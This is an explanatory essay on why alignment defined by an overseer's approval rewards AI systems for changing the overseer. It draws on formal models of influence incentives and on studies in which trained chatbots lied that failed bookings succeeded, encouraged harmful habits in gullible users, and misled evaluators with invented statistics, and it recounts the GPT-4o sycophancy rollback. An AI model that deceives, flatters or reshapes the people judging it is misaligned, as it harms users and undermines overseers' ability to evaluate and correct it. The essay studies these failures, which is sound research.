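# When the overseer can be changed: manipulability as a flaw in alignment defined by a human's wants or approval

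## What does it mean to define alignment by what an overseer wants or approves?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers have to define an aligned system before they can build one, and many of their definitions require it to do what a particular person or group wants or would approve of. That person or group is the overseer. The overseer might be someone using an assistant at home, or the paid annotators who rate a chatbot's answers.

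A capable AI system can change what a person wants, believes and approves of. In principle, then, a system could meet a definition of alignment based on an overseer's wants or approval either by serving the overseer or by changing her until she is easy to serve. How serious this problem is depends a good deal on exactly what the definition requires.

### Wants and approval

The best-known definition of alignment based on what people want comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called it "intent alignment" and said that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. His standard example of misalignment is a system whose goals conflict with humanity's, such as one trying to bring about a long-run future full of paperclips when people want human flourishing.

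Christiano uses the word "trying" to describe a motive, not a level of skill. A human assistant who sincerely tries to help her employer is aligned under this definition, even if she misreads an instruction or misses a bad side effect. More knowledge would make her a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. A system that accidentally damages its overseer's judgment while sincerely trying to help therefore also counts as aligned.

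Christiano had earlier proposed an approval-directed agent in *Abstract approval-direction*. It gives each possible action *a* a score V(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would, on reflection, consider the action good, and takes the action with the highest score. He contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which has a utility function U over ways the world might turn out and picks the action that leads to the best outcome. A goal-directed chess program plays moves that win, while an approval-directed one plays moves its overseer would think good, and these can differ if the overseer is a mediocre player.

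A companion essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, turns the idea into a training procedure. Whenever the system has to act, a learning algorithm proposes an action, which the system usually takes. Occasionally, a second algorithm can challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator grades both the proposal and the challenge, with help from any number of AI assistants of the same type. The first algorithm learns to propose the action she would grade highest if she reviewed it.

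People usually want what they approve of, but not always. Approval is a judgment a person makes at a particular moment about an action or outcome as she understands it. Someone who signs a contract without noticing one of its clauses has approved of a term she may not want.

### Why anyone would define it this way

Nobody knows how to write out human values, but it is easy to ask a person a question. Leike, Krueger and colleagues argue that designing a reward function, the numerical score that a learning system tries to raise, is hard partly because users understand their own task only implicitly. They propose learning the reward function from interaction with the user and then optimizing it. For example, most people could not define a good summary, but they can generally say which of two summaries is better.

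Judging actions also takes less wisdom than judging futures. To rank whole futures, which may span billions of years and contain societies very strange to us, a person would need to learn more than humanity yet knows and settle every open question about what she values. *Abstract approval-direction* argues that she needs to know only what the AI system knows to grade a single action well enough. Suppose the system must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, using at least as much evidence and thought as the system, but she doesn't have to find out where it actually is.

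Defining alignment by what the user would approve of produces a kind of deference with almost no extra design. An agent considering whether to take its user's brain apart to learn her preferences more exactly doesn't need a theory of ethics to predict that she won't approve. Similarly, an agent that has been firmly told to switch off will do so if its user would rate shutting down more highly, even if it believes it could do more good by staying on.

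The general idea is common well beyond Christiano's work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it as "preference matching", the thesis that a system aligned to one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. According to the paper, most approaches to alignment draw on a group of related views that includes this thesis. These approaches include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behavior, and the standard methods for training chatbots on human comparisons.

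### What "what she wants" leaves open

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an everyday example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard all that and help her order fast food. The assistant's job is to do what Alice wants, but it is unclear which of the two requests expresses what she wants.

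One problem is that "what Alice wants" doesn't specify when she wants it. When she made the rule she wanted one thing, and now that she is after a burger she wants another. One could follow the later request because it is current, or the earlier one because she made it precisely to overrule moments like this. What she will want next year should count for something too, since she will have to live with the results. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same problem for people whose moral judgments, for instance about kidney allocation, shift over time. A developer could follow the latest answers, the earlier ones or some combination, and the paper suggests that the choice should depend on why the answers changed. A considered change of mind deserves more weight than an answer someone gave without going through all the information.

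Even when the date is fixed, what Alice wants then can depend on what happens in the months before it. Carroll and colleagues continue the story with an assistant whose training rewards Alice's future satisfaction. During training it has learned that soothing her health worries produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them. In the end Alice eats badly, feels no guilt about it and is truly satisfied. She endorses what the assistant did, though on the first day she might have found the outcome horrifying. If the assistant had never touched the subject of her health, Alice might still want the salad on that same date. "What Alice wants in December" could refer to the actual December or to this hypothetical one.

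Alice's answer may also depend on how much she has thought. Hungry at eleven at night with the delivery app open, she may answer differently than she would after an hour with her test results, even on the same day and in the same course of events. Christiano builds reflection into V. He wants such agents to serve the preferences about the near future that a person would hold if she had thought about the matter properly. "Near future" limits only what the preference is about, and Alice's reasons for it can concern any later time. Her considered preference about tonight's dinner already takes her health into account, so serving it doesn't mean giving her the burger just because that would please her soonest.

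It is harder to say how long Alice should reflect. A few hours at her desk under normal conditions seems harmless, but very long hypothetical reflection might change her priorities in ways the present Alice would not recognize. Christiano himself points out this danger, and anyone who appeals to an idealized overseer has to address it.

A fuller specification might be what Alice would want for dinner on the first of December if the assistant had never talked her out of her worries and she had thought for an hour with the test results in front of her. Changing any of these conditions could change which dinner she would want.

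### Whatever she wants, or the things she wants now

Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples for its user because it thinks she likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two ways of reading the claim that it was trying to do what she wants. Read *de re* ("of the thing"), "what she wants" refers to the particular thing she does want, which is oranges, so the claim is false. Read *de dicto* ("of what is said"), the claim is true, because the assistant had the aim "do what she wants" even though it was mistaken about what that was. Christiano, who gives this example, says explicitly that he means the *de dicto* reading.

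Both readings seem problematic when Alice's wants change. On the *de re* reading, the assistant aims at the particular things she wants now, such as fewer burgers and better test results. Those aims stay fixed even if she changes her mind for good reasons, so if her doctor later tells her that the diet was a mistake, the assistant keeps pushing it. On the loosest *de dicto* reading, the assistant aims at whatever she wants, even as that changes. If she comes to want burgers, the assistant has not failed at its aim, even if it caused the change.

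It would be unfair to attribute the loosest reading to Christiano. His fruit example concerns a mistake about a settled preference, not a changing one, and an assistant can aim *de dicto* at either "whatever Alice wanted on the first of May" or "whatever Alice ends up wanting". He also uses "want" for an idealization that is hard to define, so a passing craving wouldn't automatically count. And he expects an aligned system to follow the user's wishes about how it clarifies her preferences, including when to interrupt her with a question. So he intends a *de dicto* reading in which the word "want" has to settle which date, course of events and reflection count. He concedes that this word is even more problematic than "trying", and that nobody will be able to build the system without clarifying it.

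If "want" means only what people express, a system is aligned when it satisfies expressed preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that this standard cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that win compliance by shaping what people come to want.

### How the question looks in training

Training methods settle these questions by default, even if nobody has thought about them. Explaining how is easier with the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

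The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. For Alice's assistant a state might include the time of day, what she has eaten and what she has just typed. The actions might be ordering the salad, ordering the burger, or making some remark about cholesterol. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. ("Markov" means that nothing further back in the history makes a difference to those probabilities.) The reward function R assigns a number to each step. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions in whatever state comes up, and the horizon H is the number of future steps whose reward the system takes into account. Learning then means searching for the policy with the highest expected total:

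E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the first action, s₁ the state that follows, and so on. If each step is one dinner and H is 1, only tonight's rating counts. If H is 365, a year of ratings counts, and a remark that slightly lowers tonight's rating can raise later ones enough to make up for the loss by spring.

The formula contains a single R and doesn't specify a time. If R stands for Alice's ratings, it matters which Alice does the rating, the one before or the one after any change, and this is usually determined by how developers collect the data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots, people compare several answers from a model and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot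 to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues point out that the comparisons are retrospective. The annotator judges an answer after reading it, so any effect the answer had on her comes before her judgment.

### Three ways to corrupt a verdict

To rate the assistant, Alice forms an impression of what it did and judges that by what she cares about. Software then records her rating. Interference can occur at any of these steps.

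The assistant might deceive Alice about the facts. Suppose it orders from a restaurant that fries everything and tells her the meal is grilled. Her values are intact and her rating is sincere, but she is approving a grilled meal that doesn't exist. If she saw the kitchen, she would take the rating back. *Concrete approval-directed agents* classes deception as recoverable for roughly this reason, since another AI system can rebut the false claim.

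It might instead change what she values. After months of soothing, Alice could know exactly what is in the burger and be glad about it. No hidden fact would change her verdict, which makes this case much harder than the fried fish.

The AI might instead leave Alice alone and tamper with the channel, so that the log shows five stars whichever button she pressed. Christiano classes an attack on the user's hardware as unrecoverable, because it can register approval before anyone has a chance to object. He puts threats in the same class. A frightened Alice may press "approve" even though her beliefs are true and her values are unchanged. Her report then no longer matches her judgment, so threats are closer to tampering than to persuasion.

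Approval-direction reduces the opportunities for manipulation but doesn't eliminate them. *Abstract approval-direction* observes that when people's ratings train the system, the incentive to manipulate applies only when a human looks at a proposed action, not when the system carries it out. But training could still favor proposals that distort the human's judgment as soon as she reads them, or that compromise the communication channel itself. Some safety researchers consider this reason enough to reject the approach.

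In practice, it can be hard to tell deceiving Alice from changing her values. A single reassuring sentence from the soothing assistant might both give her a false belief about her risk and teach her to mind the risk less. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to separate the two by putting everything in a person that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, into one variable, the cognitive state θ. Deception and value change both change θ, while tampering with the log changes the number the system receives without changing θ.

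## Why does such a definition reward a system for changing the overseer?

Alice's assistant learned to soothe her because that raised her future satisfaction. The reasoning behind the story doesn't depend on diets. It has four premises:

1. The overseer gives her verdict after the system has acted.
2. The action can affect that verdict by changing her, and not only by giving her something better to judge.
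3. Some states of the overseer are easier to please than others.
4. The system plans for good verdicts, or a training process selects it for getting them.

If all of these hold, a system scores better by moving the overseer into a state that is easier to please, as long as it gains more from the move than it loses by making it. An assistant that already gets the highest score through honest work gains nothing by changing the overseer. The incentive could therefore be strong in one setting and negligible in another, and it doesn't follow that every system trained on approval will end up manipulating people.

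### How well the premises hold

A system can't change a verdict that somebody fixed before the system acted. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that chooses actions by its current reward function can't tamper with that function, because the function was in place before the agent chose.

Most feedback, including the ratings used in RLHF, arrives too late to have this protection. A recommender system, which picks the next post or video a user sees, gets feedback faster, because she clicks before the post in front of her has had time to change her. But her tenth click comes after nine other posts, which could already have changed her. The argument applies as long as some verdicts follow some actions, which is true of almost any system that deals with the same person more than once.

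People can also clearly change under influence. Carroll and colleagues list fields that rely on such influence, including advertising, political campaigning, therapy and education. In therapy and education, changing the person can be the whole purpose of the service. The premise would be entirely false only for someone who would develop in exactly the same way whatever the system did.

One state of a person can be easier to please than another, most obviously because her standards are lower, as with Alice once she stops worrying. Carroll and colleagues give a less obvious reason, using *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A human and a robot earn points for finished soups, and the human gets some extra enjoyment from whichever job she likes, putting onions into pots or carrying out plates. At first she likes only the plates, but doing a job makes her like it more. Each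 soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves onions has three enjoyable moments per soup, while a player who loves plates has one. A robot that maximizes her enjoyment as it occurs therefore has a reason to change what she likes, and it can do this without speaking to her, by blocking the plates until she gives up and fetches onions.

A system can be rewarded for changing a person even if the change only makes her score everything higher. In another of their examples, a person prefers to be left alone in both of her possible states. In her ordinary state, she gives the system 5 for leaving her alone and 0 for interfering. Interfering moves her into a second state, where she gives 25 for leaving her alone and 20 for interfering. Over three steps, always leaving her alone earns 15, while interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The best policy is therefore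 to interfere at every step except the last, even though she doesn't want this in either state.

It isn't clear what it means for one state's 20 to exceed another state's 5. Adding up ratings from different states of a person assumes that the ratings sit on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute and Carroll and colleagues also worry about. But a training process that adds up clicks or stars relies on that assumption, whether or not anyone has defended it.

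The exception is an overseer who is already as pleased as possible with every outcome. A system has no reason to change such an overseer, but few real overseers are like this. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note the equivalent case of an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state of the world, which leaves the agent no reason to tamper with it.

### Selection without intent

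A system can learn to change its overseer without understanding the overseer's mind or wanting to alter it. For example, a chatbot's answers to health questions might vary a little during training, and some might open with a reassuring phrase. If the phrase makes raters feel calmer and give slightly higher marks, the training algorithm will make such openings slightly more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the chatbot could be reassuring nearly everyone.

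*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention from incentive. Intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. An incentive to control something, in the technical sense used below, concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from having that control. The chatbot's training gives it the incentive, but it may have no intention at all. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues leave open how sophisticated an agent must be to exploit a route to higher reward. It might take advanced causal reasoning, but they also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that competence often comes before comprehension.

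Without intent, selection can only reinforce behavior that the system happens to produce during training, whereas a planner can work out a maneuver that nobody has tried. Selection is therefore likely to favor small, common moves such as reassurance and flattery over elaborate campaigns. The absence of intent also makes the influence harder to catch. Someone who searches the chatbot's reasoning for a scheme won't find one, and if she asks whether it is manipulating her, a sincere "no" wouldn't rule it out.

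Under Christiano's definition, a chatbot like this can still count as aligned if it is sincerely trying to help. But Alice is no better off than she would be with a scheming assistant, because her standards have dropped just as far.

### Why better training does not repair it

When a trained system behaves badly, developers usually suspect the training. Suppose a chatbot learned to write long answers because its raters liked them, and it still writes them for an overseer who wants short ones. It doesn't meet the definition "do what the overseer approves of", and better training data should help.

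The soothing assistant meets that definition because Alice's approval is sincere. A stronger training process would only have produced the soothing remarks sooner. Any definition that relies on the overseer's judgment after the system has influenced her has this flaw, because changing her is one way to satisfy it.

A small simulated world from the reward-tampering paper illustrates what such a definition lacks. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designers want only diamonds. One setting determines whether a rock earns +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The agent can flip these settings by stepping on particular tiles. At the start they wrongly reward rocks, but visiting the user's tile corrects them. The agent that collects the most reward makes sure both settings are at +1, then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

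Everitt and colleagues can call this tampering because their model contains two reward functions. The agent can alter the implemented one, but not the intended one, which rewards diamonds throughout. If there were no intended function and the task were defined as whatever the settings reward, the agent that flipped the switch would have done its job perfectly. "Whatever the overseer ends up approving of" defines the task in this second way. Her judgment is the only standard, and it is part of the world, so the system can change it.

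Cryptographers define security by a standard that the attacker can't change. In one common definition of secure encryption, an attacker submits two messages, a second party tosses a coin to choose one of them and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power guesses right noticeably more than half the time. However cunning the attacker is, it can't change how the coin landed or what counts as a correct guess. The approval definition is more like a version in which the scheme counts as secure if the second party feels that her secret is safe, and the attacker can talk to her before she decides.

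A patient who comes out of therapy wanting different things may be much better off, even if her earlier self would have recoiled at the change. So if Alice sincerely approves of the outcome, it sometimes seems right to say that no one is entitled to call it a failure. But a good therapist and a cult recruiter both meet the definition if they leave a satisfied person behind, so an overseer can't use it to find out whether her system is serving her or manipulating her.

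### A model in which the person can change

The ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function, so it has no way to express any of this. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which consists of

⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩

S and A are the states of the world and the system's actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. The transition function T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) now gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as her surroundings. Each θ has its own reward function, and R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score the person would give to that step if she were in state θ.

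Informally, R_θ is the reward function that the best available learning method would produce if someone applied it to the person while she was in state θ. Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while she is in some other state. For example, worried Alice has a view about what the assistant should do once she has stopped worrying, and unworried Alice has a view about how it should have treated her before.

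A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total when R_θ scores the entire run. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. In that case, somebody has to decide which states of the person get to do the scoring. One option is to let her state at each moment score that moment, which gives the *real-time reward* objective:

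U_RT = R_{θ₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ₁}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Another is to let her state at the end score everything, which gives the *final reward* objective:

U_FR = R_{θ_H}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ_H}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ_H}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to real-time reward, because each click records the user's response at the time. Standard RLHF is closer to final reward because it uses retrospective comparisons.

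A designer who treats θ as part of the state of the world, and keeps a single reward function that depends on it, must still choose which θ to use when scoring a step that begins in one cognitive state and ends in another. The most natural choice is the θ at the start of the step, and a designer who makes it by default adopts real-time reward again without noticing that there was a choice.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

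In the simplest example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores the conspiracy content at −100, and influenced Bob scores it at +100. The scores for doing nothing come from an example in the paper's appendix with the same mathematical structure, where natural Bob gives +10 and influenced Bob gives −100.

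The case is normatively ambiguous because no policy can be the best by both natural Bob's and influenced Bob's standards. Over ten steps, natural Bob would give 100 points to a system that always left him alone and −1,000 to one that always influenced him. Influenced Bob would give −1,000 to the first and 1,000 to the second.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Leaving him alone earns 10 points a step under either objective, because he never changes. If the system always influences him, real-time reward uses natural Bob's score of −100 for the first step and influenced Bob's score of +100 for every later step. Final reward uses influenced Bob's score of +100 for every step, including the first.

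| Number of steps | Always do nothing (either objective) | Always influence (real-time reward) | Always influence (final reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

No mixture of the two policies gets more reward than the better of the two. So under real-time reward, influencing the overseer gets the system more reward whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Under final reward, it does so even if the system takes only one action.

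A defender of real-time reward could say that if these scores are right, the system *should* influence Bob, since he has more good moments that way. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the two Bobs score on the same scale, which is the point in dispute. The defender could also say that if natural Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have given a much worse score than −100. But the penalty needed to prevent the influence depends on the horizon, and over a year of daily steps it would have to exceed 32,750 points. And if natural Bob may inflate his scores to get his way, influenced Bob may do the same, so the two could keep raising the stakes indefinitely.

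The example in the appendix has the same scores and transitions as Bob's but a different story. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudges while she is tired but wants them once she has some energy. Many people would be less troubled by this than by what happens to Bob, and some would approve. The scores and transitions can therefore show that an objective favors influence, but not whether that influence is manipulation.

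### Long horizons

In Bob's case, the balance shifted at the third step because the early loss happened only once, while the later gains kept coming. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward, under fairly strict conditions. The DR-MDP must be finite and have deterministic transitions. The person must have exactly two possible cognitive states and start in the first. She moves to the second only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state of the world that it can reach, and she can't change back.

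Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step in the very long run. The theorem compares the average that some policy π can achieve from the moment just after the influence with the best average achievable by any policy that never influences her. If, for some positive number ε,

r̄(π, after influence) − max r̄(never influence) > ε

then every optimal policy influences her, provided the horizon is long enough.

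The proof mostly compares a one-time loss with a recurring gain. The system needs some fixed number of steps to reach the point where it can influence the person, and it may lose something along the way. After that, it does better than any policy that leaves her alone by more than ε per step on average. As the horizon grows, the fixed loss per step shrinks toward zero, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss.

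Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system stops. If he never recovered, it would easily apply, because the long-run averages would be 100 after influence and 10 without it.

The inequality makes precise the premise that some states are easier to please, and it does not always hold. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less. The changed readers are harder to please over time, so a longer horizon removes the incentive to change them instead of creating it. A short horizon therefore offers no general protection. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the horizon must be for the incentive to appear. Where influence is slow or takes many resources, the required horizon could be longer than any that developers would use. But when the inequality holds, lengthening the horizon never removes the problem, and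 developers have good reasons to want systems that plan further ahead.

### Two tests for an influence incentive

The arithmetic for Bob was easy because all the numbers were given, but designers rarely have them. *Causal influence diagrams* can help designers find influence incentives from the structure of a problem alone. A diagram shows the system's decisions, the quantities it maximizes and whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes one for a recommender that picks posts to get clicks. Its arrows lead from the posts to the clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit her interests, but the path through her opinions means the system could instead use polarizing posts that make her clicks more predictable.

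In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) define a *control incentive* to describe what the system stands to gain from such a route. Suppose the user reads the posts that an optimal policy actually chooses, but with the opinions she would have had after some different posts. If her expected clicks would change, then the system's decision affects the score through her opinions. A control incentive exists if every optimal policy has this feature in at least one situation that can arise. An earlier definition required only that the system would gain from being able to set a variable at will. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it has no means of doing so.

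Under this definition, a diagram allows a control incentive on the overseer's cognitive state if and only if a directed path runs from the system's decision, through that state, to its reward. "Allows" means that some way of filling in the numbers would produce the incentive. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but an existing path shows only that it is possible, because an arrow means that one thing can depend on another and the actual dependence might be zero. *The Reasons that Agents Act* adds that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path exists, so a missing path also rules out deliberate manipulation in that paper's sense.

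Carroll and colleagues use a different test. They start with the probability distribution over the ways the person's cognitive state might develop under the do-nothing policy. A policy influences her if it produces a different distribution. An objective has an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for that objective influences her. Applying this test requires enough of the actual numbers to find the optimal policies, but it gives a definite yes or no.

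The tests can disagree, as in Bob's case at two steps under real-time reward. The best plan is to leave him alone, which scores 20 points. Bob then develops exactly as he would have anyway, so there is no influence incentive by the test of Carroll and colleagues. But there is a path from the first action through Bob's second state to the second score. The formal definition of a control incentive covers only a single decision, so we treat the two-step plan as one. If the system still did nothing but Bob had somehow become a conspiracy theorist by the second step, the total would be 10 − 100 = −90. Bob's state therefore affects the score, so there is a control incentive, which in this case favors keeping him as he is.

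The opposite disagreement is more worrying. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The overseer's state doesn't affect that reward, so no path runs through it and the path test finds no control incentive. But random actions might well change her, and if they do, every optimal policy influences her. The path test treats this influence as an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues count it as an incentive, because they doubt the common assumption that accidental influence is milder than influence an objective directly favors. Their broader test is safer for an overseer who wants to keep judging well, but it also has a gap. If one optimal policy doesn't influence her and another manipulates her for the same score, the test finds no incentive, and training could still produce the manipulative one.

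It also depends on a do-nothing policy, which is easy to specify for a trainer who can stay silent but much harder for a news feed that has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the do-nothing option and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the baseline, a feed of ordinary news would count as influencing its readers, rather than a feed of clickbait.

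## What evidence is there that systems trained on approval influence the people who judge them?

An influence incentive is a property of the best policies for an objective, but training might never find those policies, and real people might not change as they do in a theoretical model. A complete demonstration would show a system learning from people's approval to act in a way that changes them, then earning more approval because they changed. Most studies cover only part of this. There is fairly strong evidence that training on approval can give people false beliefs about the work they are judging, but much less that it changes what they value. The clearest result on values comes from simulated users.

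### A recommender that moves its users

Nobody can directly observe the preferences of a real platform's users, but researchers can observe those of simulated users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates people who repeatedly pick one item from a recommender's list. Each person enjoys an item more the better it matches her tastes, and her tastes drift toward those she expects the available content to satisfy. The paper adapts this rule for drift from an economic theory of how people come to choose their preferences.

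In one experiment, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a long run of interactions moved users' tastes far from where they started and into one narrow region. A "myopic" recommender, trained to maximize only the immediate response, moved them in the same direction, but less strongly.

The long-horizon recommender scored a total of 7.49 against the myopic one's 5.71 when its choices were judged by the tastes users had at each moment, but −0.08 against 1.99 when they were judged by the tastes users started with. It engaged users more, but with content they would at first have found worthless.

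This is a change in values that requires no deception. But the researchers designed the simulated users' psychology. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, and so easier to engage, and they say they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change preferences. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary training algorithm can learn to raise engagement by changing users' preferences when that is possible, but not how often it is possible on real platforms.

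### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its answers. Each round of training used new conversations and made answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely. The algorithm tried new behavior only through random variation in the chatbot's answers.

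Even so, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings the researchers built. In one, a user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Users tended to punish the chatbot for mentioning the error, so it learned to deceive them by saying the booking had gone through.

In another setting, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, the simulation gives her a pleasant experience, and she rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful activity. Here the chatbot raises its ratings by changing the user's state before she gives them. However, Williams and colleagues call their own setup unrealistic.

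In the remaining two settings, the chatbot learned to encourage a harmful habit when the user wanted encouragement, and to agree with the politics a user revealed in her question, however extreme. In both cases, the user rates a single reply that endorses something she already wanted or believed. The chatbot can get a good rating without changing her, by learning what she will reward. These results therefore show training exploiting a weakness that was already there in the user's judgment, rather than creating one.

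Most real people wouldn't give a thumbs-up to a therapist who encouraged their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into "gameable" users, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and others who were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from context and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. They found that this effect didn't depend on telling the model outright that these users were gullible.

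This targeting follows from the reward, since a chatbot scores highest by treating gameable users badly and everyone else well. The targeting also makes the damage hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed little change after training, and they showed no difference between the original model and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users.

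The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip in ways the filter did not flag as harmful, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

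Williams and colleagues reproduced the main result with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps didn't produce much more harm than runs with one or two, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The runs are therefore not evidence for or against the theoretical claim that longer horizons strengthen the incentive.

When a trained chatbot wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive her for her own benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't establish that the chatbot intended to manipulate her.

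### Real evaluators and wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best experiment with human judges, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to check a model's work before and after a fairly standard round of RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers.

For the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a question with two possible answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model chose one answer and argued for it, and the reader had three minutes to decide which was correct. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run tests. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task. They paid evaluators more for correct decisions and didn't tell them which version of the model they were checking.

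Two of the reward models were trained on human judgments, one on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers lacked enough human ratings for programming, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. The results of these tests correlated with individual evaluators' judgments almost as strongly as the evaluators' judgments correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

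| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the model's correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The trained model invented authoritative-sounding statistics, picked misleading quotations and defended wrong answers more consistently than before. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

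Wen and colleagues also checked other explanations for the increase in evaluators' errors. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained model's work as on the original's, so they did not appear to be making less effort. The increase was also not limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained. When the researchers rewarded a model for true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This last comparison matters most because it ties the misleading arguments to the flawed reward rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

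This experiment shows deception, since the evaluators would have withdrawn their approval if they had seen the answer key. Wen and colleagues measured how hard the new outputs were to judge. They say that RLHF weakened people's ability to evaluate, but they didn't test whether the evaluators became worse at judging anything else. People with an hour instead of three minutes might have caught more of the errors, although many of the ratings companies collect come from people who spend less time than that.

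### The GPT-4o rollback

In 2025, OpenAI inadvertently showed how user ratings can affect a commercial product. On April 25, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included other changes, such as ones to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI's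 shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

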